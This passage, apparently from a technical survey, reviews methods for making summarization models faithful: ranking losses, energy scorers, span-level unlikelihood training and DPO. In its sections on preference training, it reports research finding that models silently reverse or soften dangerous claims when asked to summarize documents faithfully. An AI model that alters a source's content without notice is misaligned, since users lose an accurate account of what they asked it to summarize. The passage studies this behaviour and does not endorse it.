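A third approach is to have the model write several summaries of each training article, rank them by quality, and train the model to give the better ones a higher probability. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) first tested how well BART already did this. For each CNN/DailyMail article, it compared the candidate summaries with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores. BART gave the higher-scoring one a higher probability only 54.80% of the time, hardly more than chance.

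Their loss compares every pair of candidates, numbered from best to worst:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_i \sum_{j > i} \max\big(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

The score $f$ is the length-normalized log-likelihood, so training on this loss directly changes the quantity that many contrastive tests compare. Suppose the best candidate scores −0.60, the second scores −0.50, and the margin $\lambda$ is 0.01. The loss for this pair is 0.11, and training raises the best candidate's score and lowers the other's until the best candidate leads by at least 0.01.

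After training with both this loss and the likelihood loss, the model gave the better candidate a higher probability 79.63% of the time. Some of the gain carried over to summaries written by PEGASUS, where the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE rose from 0.12 to 0.28. Wider beam searches also began to help. Going from 4 to 100 beams lowered plain BART's ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 42.79 but raised the new model's from 47.78 to 48.23.

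"Better" here means closer to the human summary, not more faithful. One published example is about a youth cup match that Chelsea won. The new model's summary places the match at the Etihad Stadium and calls Chelsea "the home side", although the human summary mentions a match report from Manchester City's academy stadium. On XSum, where most references contain unsupported details, ranking by ROUGE could reward a model for adding such details.

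The model copied less from the articles. The share of its two-word sequences that weren't in the article rose from 9% to 24%, compared with 49% in the human summaries. It also stopped writing "click here", a phrase BART had learned from the reference summaries and put in 96 test summaries. However, when trained with the ranking loss alone, the model could no longer write summaries, though it could still score them.

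Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, compared four losses of this type in a method called SLiC. The simplest did best. It takes a better candidate $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ and uses their plain log-likelihoods:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \beta - \log p(y^+ \mid x) + \log p(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

SLiC scores candidate summaries by how similar their internal representations are to those of the reference. It improved average ROUGE by about 4%, and the benefit persisted in models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. The models also repeated themselves less and no longer needed a length correction when generating. Unlike BRIO, SLiC kept about 85% of its gain without a second loss to keep the model close to its original training. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness either.

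Newer methods still use BRIO's loss but order the candidate summaries differently. Earlier work used GPT models as judges, and *SCURank* (2026) replaces ROUGE with a ranking by how much important information each summary contains. This ranking again rewards informativeness, and an informative summary can still be unfaithful.

Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, found that relevance and faithfulness can conflict. They trained models to summarize long hospital records and scientific papers. On chemistry papers, training on the most and least relevant candidate summaries raised relevance by 0.05 standard deviations but lowered faithfulness by 0.17. On hospital records, the same way of selecting candidates improved both.

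In a separate experiment, Adams and colleagues used CLIFF's type of loss and varied the wrong summaries used for training. The most useful wrong summaries stayed close to the source's wording and had a high probability under the model. This makes sense, because a model gains little from training against summaries it would never write. The evaluation used automatic scores, including BARTScore, so it may partly reward copying from the source.

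### Leaving the choice to a separate scorer

Another option is to leave the ranking by probability alone and train a scorer to choose between candidates. In *EnergySum*, the method of Zeng, Yin and colleagues, in *Improving Consistency for Text Summarization with Energy Functions*, the scorer gives each whole summary a number called its energy, which should be low for correct summaries $y^+$ and high for wrong ones $y^-$. One part of the training loss, averaged over examples, is

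$$L_E = \max\big(0,\; E(y^+) + 10\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\; -5 - E(y^-)\big)^2$$

The training loss is zero when correct summaries have an energy of −10 or less and wrong ones have an energy of −5 or more. The summarizer then writes a varied set of candidates, and the program picks the one with the lowest energy instead of the highest probability. Even with a perfect scorer, the summarizer itself might still give an unfaithful summary a higher probability than the human-written one.

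On CNN/DailyMail, scores on FEQA, another question-answering measure, rose from 18.06 for BART to 41.92, while ROUGE-1 fell from 43.86 to 43.38. Human summaries scored 30.94 on FEQA, so the measure may reflect something besides faithfulness. On XSum, FEQA rose by about one point and ROUGE-1 fell by two. CLIFF scored 25.28 on FEQA there, below plain BART's 29.13, even though CLIFF's own study had found an improvement using QuestEval. These gains are hard to trust because they depend so much on the choice of measure. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that their scorer learned from simulated errors, which may limit its use on other errors.

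### Marking the exact words that are wrong

Penalizing a whole summary for one wrong name also penalizes the correct words around it. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* avoids this by marking the wrong words. Four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarized articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and chats from SAMSum, and GPT-4o marked every passage that was inconsistent with the source. Of the resulting 111,897 training summaries, 47,678 had at least one marked passage. In those, the share of marked tokens ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B on CNN/DailyMail to 43% for Llama 3.2 1B on SAMSum.

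The study compares three ways to use the marked tokens, $H$. In each, a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the wrong examples. Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training both apply the ordinary likelihood loss, with weight $1-\epsilon$, to faithful summaries. For the marked tokens, they use

$$L_{\text{ascent}} = \epsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\epsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log\big(1 - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big)$$

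Gradient ascent and unlikelihood both act directly on probability, but they differ once a wrong token has become rare. Before weighting by $\epsilon$, gradient ascent pushes down the token's raw score in proportion to $1-p$, and unlikelihood in proportion to $p$. At a probability of 0.01, gradient ascent still pushes at 99% of full strength and unlikelihood at 1%. The loss for gradient ascent has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it while degrading everything else the model has learned.

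Task vector negation changes the network's weights instead. The researchers train one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, and record how far each copy's weights moved from the original $\theta_0$. They then add the first change, $\tau_{\text{pos}}$, and subtract the second, $\tau_{\text{neg}}$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + (1-\epsilon)\,\tau_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon\,\tau_{\text{neg}}$$

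This affects probabilities only through the weights. The baseline was training on the faithful summaries alone. On SAMSum, the consistency scores from G-Eval, which has GPT-4o rate summaries on a scale up to 5, were:

| Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.035 | 4.094 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.170 | 4.176 | 4.342 | 4.231 |
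| OLMo 2 7B | 4.528 | 4.546 | 4.675 | 4.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |

Unlikelihood training, the most effective method according to the abstract, had the best average score over the four models, 4.48 against 4.43 for task vector negation and 4.33 for the baseline, and it improved every model. But task vector negation did better on the two larger models. With Llama 3.1 8B, it also had the highest AlignScore, a rating from a separate fact-checking model, on all three datasets.

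Unlikelihood training was the least sensitive to its settings and still helped with $\epsilon$ at 0.7. Gradient ascent worked only with $\epsilon$ at about 0.01, and larger values left the model unable to write coherent text.

In one chat, Pam needs someone to pick up balloons, and Robert agrees and asks her to text him the store's address. The baseline summary said that Robert would provide the address. After unlikelihood training, the summary correctly said that he asked for it. The summary produced after task vector negation contained a new error, saying that Pam wanted help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning.

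BARTScore fell in most cases while the other two scores rose. The researchers suspect this is because their training lowers the probability of wrong tokens. But a separate BART computes the score, so the training can affect it only by changing what the summaries contain. The researchers also describe using BARTScore in reverse, as the probability of the article given the summary. Leaving out a doubtful detail can make a summary more faithful but also make the article harder to predict from it, which lowers this score.

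GPT-4o both marked the training errors and gave the G-Eval scores, so a type of error it overlooks would be missing from both the labels and the scores. AlignScore also rose, which is a partial safeguard against this problem. The wrong examples were real mistakes by current models, but the test summaries came from the same models and datasets. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gains extend to unfamiliar errors. It measured only the quality of the output, not whether the gold summary became more probable than a wrong one. It also did not include preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

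## How preference training changes the ranking in large language models

Many large language models also go through preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. This training can leave a wrong ranking in place because the most common loss compares the model only with its own earlier state. A model can improve a great deal by that standard and still give the worse answer a higher probability.

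### Stages of training

Developers first train a large language model to predict general text, which produces the base model. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum likelihood training on good answers to prompts.

Preference training adds an explicit signal about wrong answers. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that get a high reward, and penalize it for moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

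Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of an answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the model that makes the best trade-off between the two is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

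$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

No one can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The method, known as DPO, therefore trains the language model directly on the pairs. For a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, its loss is

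$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each training step pushes the log-likelihood of the better answer up and that of the worse one down. The push is strongest for pairs on which the model has improved least since training began. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

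Some developers add a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's answer, such as the solution to a math problem, and rewards the model if the answer is correct. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* points out that these rewards don't measure whether a summary follows its source.

### A low loss and a wrong ranking

Let $d$ be the log-likelihood of the better answer minus that of the worse one, so that the ranking is correct when $d$ is above zero. The DPO loss is then

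$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d - d_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The loss depends only on how much $d$ has changed since the start of training. Suppose the starting model has $d_{\text{ref}} = -20$, training raises $d$ by 15, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls from 0.69 to $-\log \sigma(1.5) \approx 0.20$. But $d$ is now −5, so the worse answer is still about 148 times as probable as the better one. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to $d$ has also dropped, from 0.5 to 0.18 of its maximum, so training now does less to correct the ranking.

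Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the starting log-ratio is $-c$, the ranking is correct only once the loss is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.13 for a starting log-ratio of −20 and 0.007 for −50.

They also measured the ranking in models that had already been through preference training. Their measure is pairwise accuracy, applied to answers that people had compared. On the validation data of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and answers, four models with about 7 billion parameters gave these results:

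| Model | Log-likelihood per token | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 42% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 42% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 40% |

Length probably explains much of the difference between the columns, because people often prefer the longer answer, while plain log-likelihood tends to be lower for longer answers. But the models did little better than chance even after the correction for length.

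Some of these failures would remain even if training worked perfectly. If 80% of people prefer one answer, the ideal model under the DPO objective raises $d$ by $\ln(0.8/0.2)/\beta$. For $\beta = 0.1$ this is 13.9, too little to correct a pair that started at −20. If 90% prefer it, the increase is 22.0, which is just enough. Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy that ideal training would give the four models over a range of $\beta$ values. The median was between 93% and 99% for plain log-likelihood. These figures depend partly on how one treats unanimous votes, for which the formula gives an infinite increase. Still, 40% is so far below them that the models must have stopped far short of the ideal.

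Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the model widened the margin between the two replies in pairs it already ranked correctly. Longer training corrected more pairs, but by then the model was overfitting.

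The simplest version of Zhao and colleagues' SLiC method doesn't have this problem, because its loss doesn't include the starting model and reaches zero only when the better text leads by a fixed margin. Removing the starting model has a drawback, though. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Pythia's answers with those of another model at different points in DPO training. At first, Pythia's answers won more often as its ranking improved. Once its weights had moved far from their starting values, the ranking kept improving but the answers got worse.

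The DPO loss also doesn't determine where the probability goes. Suppose the better answer falls from a log-likelihood of −20 to −25 and the worse one from −22 to −42. The difference has grown by 15, so the loss is again 0.20, but the better answer is now 148 times less probable. The lost probability has gone to other texts, which may be better or worse than either answer.

All these pairs concern general preference, not faithfulness, and the two answers to a prompt can be completely different texts. A faithful summary and a copy with one wrong name should usually start with much closer log-probabilities. If the wrong copy's log-probability is only 2 higher, the ranking becomes correct when the loss reaches 0.60, a small drop from 0.69. DPO could therefore work much better on such pairs than it did for Chen and colleagues, if the training data include them.

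### Summaries of claims the model has learned to reject

Ordinary preference data may instead teach a model to be unfaithful. If a document makes a dangerous or offensive claim, a faithful summary has to repeat it, but people who compare answers for harmlessness may prefer a summary that doesn't.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* tests for this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair are identical except for their central claim, which each presents as the conclusion of a large study. One version agrees with what language models have generally learned, such as that babies should sleep on their backs, while the other says they should sleep on their stomachs. The pairs fall into three groups: safety (health and science misinformation and social stereotypes), knowledge (plain facts and mathematics), and disputed questions on which models should have no firm view.

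Each model wrote a one-sentence summary of every document by greedy decoding. Another language model judged whether the summaries were faithful, and it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on all 100 examples they checked. The main measure, called the FaithGap, is the percentage of faithful summaries for agreeing documents minus the percentage for conflicting ones. The developers of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 have published these models at several stages of training, which makes it possible to follow the gap:

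| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, and the last stage reduced it only slightly or not at all. Nearly all of the increase came from the conflicting documents. For OLMo 3 7B, the share of faithful summaries fell from 94.3% to 86.8% on conflicting documents and from 99.3% to 98.1% on agreeing ones.

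The judge's standard differs from the strict definition of faithfulness. The judge counts a summary as unfaithful if it says that a study "claims" something the document calls confirmed, although a reader could infer the weaker statement from the document. It also counts a refusal to summarize as unfaithful, but not a faithful summary followed by a separate warning. After DPO, 13.2% of OLMo 3 7B's summaries of conflicting documents were unfaithful by this standard. In 5.4% the model only softened the claim, and in 4.3% it reversed the claim without notice.

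Silent reversals were much more common in Tulu 3 70B. During DPO, they rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of its summaries of conflicting documents on safety topics. Softened claims rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, so a reader could not detect most of the new errors without the source. GPT-4o sometimes made the same error even when instructed to report only what the document states. One document claimed that nuclear radiation causes immediate death at any dose, but GPT-4o's summary said that the study had found evidence refuting this.

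Such reversals may be rare outside the test. The researchers also had seven models summarize 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, with and without step-by-step reasoning first. Only two of the 4,592 summaries reversed the claim. Without reasoning first, the models still summarized between 37% and 46% of the posts unfaithfully, mostly by softening the claims. The posts were short and informal, whereas the test documents present false claims as firmly as possible.

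### The same summaries at four stages

The FaithGap measures what a model writes. The paper also reports a contrastive test, which uses only OLMo 3 7B. For each document, the researchers sampled 128 summaries from the final model and labelled them as faithful or unfaithful. They kept the documents with at least one of each and scored these fixed summaries with the base model and with the models after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after training with verifiable rewards.

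The score is length-normalized PMI, the default in FIB. The paper calls it a log-likelihood, but its formula subtracts the summary's log-likelihood without the document. The result is pairwise accuracy, averaged over documents as in FacEval.

The share stayed above 50% at every stage of training, so by this score the model favored faithful summaries overall. On safety topics, the share dropped clearly at the DPO stage, and training with verifiable rewards reversed only part of the drop, leaving the final model's share below the base model's. The average difference in score between faithful and unfaithful summaries on these topics also fell sharply at DPO. On the other two groups of topics, DPO made little difference, and the final model's share was above the base model's. The paper presents these results as curves without listing the values.

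This is the most direct evidence so far that preference training can weaken a language model's ranking of faithful over unfaithful summaries. Both texts in each pair come from the same model, so neither has an advantage from being machine-written. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how the model ranks human-written summaries.

The choice of summaries may affect the comparison between stages. They all come from the final model, so they are typical of its output but may be much less typical of the base model's. Summaries sampled after supervised fine-tuning might give a different curve. The selection also excludes documents that the final model summarized always faithfully or always unfaithfully.

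PMI probably makes the ranking look better here than plain log-likelihood would. If a document recommends that babies sleep on their stomachs, a summary that reverses this matches the advice in most other texts, so it is fairly probable even without the document. PMI subtracts this advantage. In FIB, switching from log-likelihood to PMI reversed BLOOM's result on XSum. So a model can score above 50% by PMI and still give the reversed summary a higher probability.

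The ranking and the output also changed differently. On safety topics, OLMo 3 7B's FaithGap rose from 5.9 points to 17.6 during DPO, as the ranking dropped. It then rose slightly to 18.4, while the ranking partly recovered. On facts and mathematics, FaithGap rose from 9.7 to 13.7 and then to 15.3, although the ranking hardly dropped during DPO and ended above its starting level. The two measures need not move together, because greedy decoding produces one summary per document and a small change in token probabilities can alter that summary completely.

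### Is DPO to blame?

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* suggests that the ranking changes because preference data mark faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse answer. The model would then learn that repeating a claim it has learned to reject is a serious mistake, while an unfaithful summary is a minor one.

To test the role of safety data, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the published Tulu 3 data, once in full and once without examples in which the assistant refuses, warns or otherwise avoids harm. Removing these examples lowered the FaithGap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety topics, but raised it from 20.8 to 25.0 on facts and mathematics. The paper concludes that safety training is a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics. But more than 80% of the gap on those topics remained without the safety data, so other parts of the training must matter more,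 unless the filter missed many relevant examples.

The researchers also checked whether the reward model published with Tulu 3 favors unfaithful answers. For each case, they wrote one faithful and one unfaithful answer from fixed templates to keep length and style similar. The reward model gave the faithful answer a higher score in 97.4% of pairs on disputed questions, 78.6% on safety topics and 78.0% on facts and mathematics. The faithful answer's average lead on safety topics was only about a quarter as large as on disputed questions. The reward model therefore generally favors faithful answers, but less strongly where the models are least faithful.

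Within these groups, however, the reward model's scores poorly predict which topics the language model summarizes unfaithfully. For documents with false everyday facts, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, the reward model favored the faithful answer in only 23.1% of pairs, yet the final Tulu 3 8B summarized 67.3% of such documents faithfully. For social stereotypes, the reward model favored the faithful answer in about 86% of pairs, but the language model was faithful only 50.0% of the time.

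Wording also affects the reward model's scores. When the researchers replaced the templates with model-written answers, the reward model scored the unfaithful ones slightly higher on safety topics, though the difference could easily be chance. They suggest that these answers were fluent corrections, which the reward model scored highly for their quality.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the preference pairs themselves. They started from the fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B and repeated only the DPO stage, with 1,119 pairs in which the better answer was a faithful summary of a conflicting document and the worse one was unfaithful. This reduced the FaithGap from 21.6 points to 10.7. (The 21.6 differs from the 26.1 above because this test used no system prompt, the general instruction that precedes a user's request.) The results for the fine-tuned model put this improvement in perspective:

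| Tulu 3 8B | Faithful, agreeing | Faithful, conflicting | FaithGap | Faithful, conflicting, safety topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 94.7% | 88.4% | 6.3 | 86.0% |
| After the original DPO | 95.7% | 74.1% | 21.6 | 55.2% |
| After DPO with the new pairs | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 | 85.0% |

Retraining with the new pairs avoided most of the damage from the original DPO stage, but it did not make the model more faithful to conflicting documents than it had been before DPO. The researchers didn't measure whether the retrained model was still as safe and capable as the original.

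This result suggests that the preference data matter more than the DPO formula, since the same formula did far less harm with different pairs. The researchers don't attribute the whole gap to DPO, noting that supervised fine-tuning had already caused part of it (9.7 of 21.8 points in their own training run with the full data). Another algorithm might also learn the same behavior from the same preferences. Separating the effects of algorithm and data would require training several models on identical preferences with different algorithms, which the researchers leave to future work.

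### Preference pairs made for faithfulness

*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) uses DPO specifically to make summaries more faithful. It first fine-tunes a language model on half of a dataset. For the other half, it uses the human reference as the better text and generates an unfaithful one as the worse text. Each token of the unfaithful text usually comes from the fine-tuned model, but with probability $\alpha$ it comes from the original pretrained model, which has no access to the document. The result is fluent, but parts of it come from general language patterns rather than from the source.

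For Llama 2 7B, the method compares with ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset as follows, by AlignScore for faithfulness and ROUGE-L for overlap with the human reference:

| Dataset | AlignScore, fine-tuning | AlignScore, SCOPE | ROUGE-L, fine-tuning | ROUGE-L, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 80.66 | 83.67 | 45.20 | 42.15 |
| XSum | 56.25 | 65.10 | 34.92 | 27.58 |
| PubMed (medical articles) | 46.89 | 58.17 | 24.58 | 24.00 |

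GPT-4 also judged the SCOPE summary more faithful in 61% of comparisons on XSum and less faithful in 36%. CLIFF, the contrastive method that had improved BART, had little effect on this larger model, raising AlignScore by about one point on XSum and lowering it by one on PubMed. People rated the output only for the task of describing tables in words, where they preferred SCOPE in 40% of comparisons and ordinary fine-tuning in 15%.

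The gain on XSum is surprising because most XSum references contain details that the article doesn't support, and SCOPE treats these references as the better texts. The model probably learned more from the worse texts, which contain even more unsupported material. The large drop in ROUGE-L fits this explanation, since a summary that leaves out unsupported details shares fewer words with a reference that includes them. Duong and colleagues likewise suggest that the model moved away from the patterns it had learned in fine-tuning.

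Duong and colleagues also tracked the log-likelihoods of the references and the unfaithful texts during training on the task with tables. When $\alpha$ was low, the unfaithful texts were almost the same as the model's normal output. Training then lowered the log-likelihood of both texts, and the model began to repeat itself. When $\alpha$ was high, the unfaithful texts had so little to do with the source that the model could easily distinguish them from the references and learned almost nothing. At 0.5, the log-likelihood of the unfaithful texts fell while that of the references held steady. Duong and colleagues saw similar patterns in summarization and recommend setting $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

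DPO may not work best on pairs of summaries that differ by a single wrong word. Correcting the ranking of such a pair takes only a small change in log-likelihood, but because the summaries share nearly all their words, training may also lower the probability of the shared words. This happened in the version of unlikelihood training that penalized every token of a wrong summary.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, make the worse summaries by adding errors to reference summaries. A language model replaces names and other details with false ones, then rewrites one or more sentences to include unsupported information. The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 models on these pairs and report a faithfulness score for each size:

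| Parameters | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO improved on fine-tuning in the two smaller models but not in the larger ones. Lakara and colleagues conclude that preference training has less effect as models grow. But the larger models already scored high before any of this training, so a benefit might still appear with harder documents.

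The type of error mattered for the smallest model. Its score was 0.71, slightly below the score from fine-tuning, when the worse summaries contained only false names and details. Adding one rewritten sentence with unsupported information raised it to 0.77, but rewriting half or more of the summary instead brought it back to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues think that if the worse summary differs too much from the better one, the model learns to imitate the better one's style rather than to stay faithful to the source.
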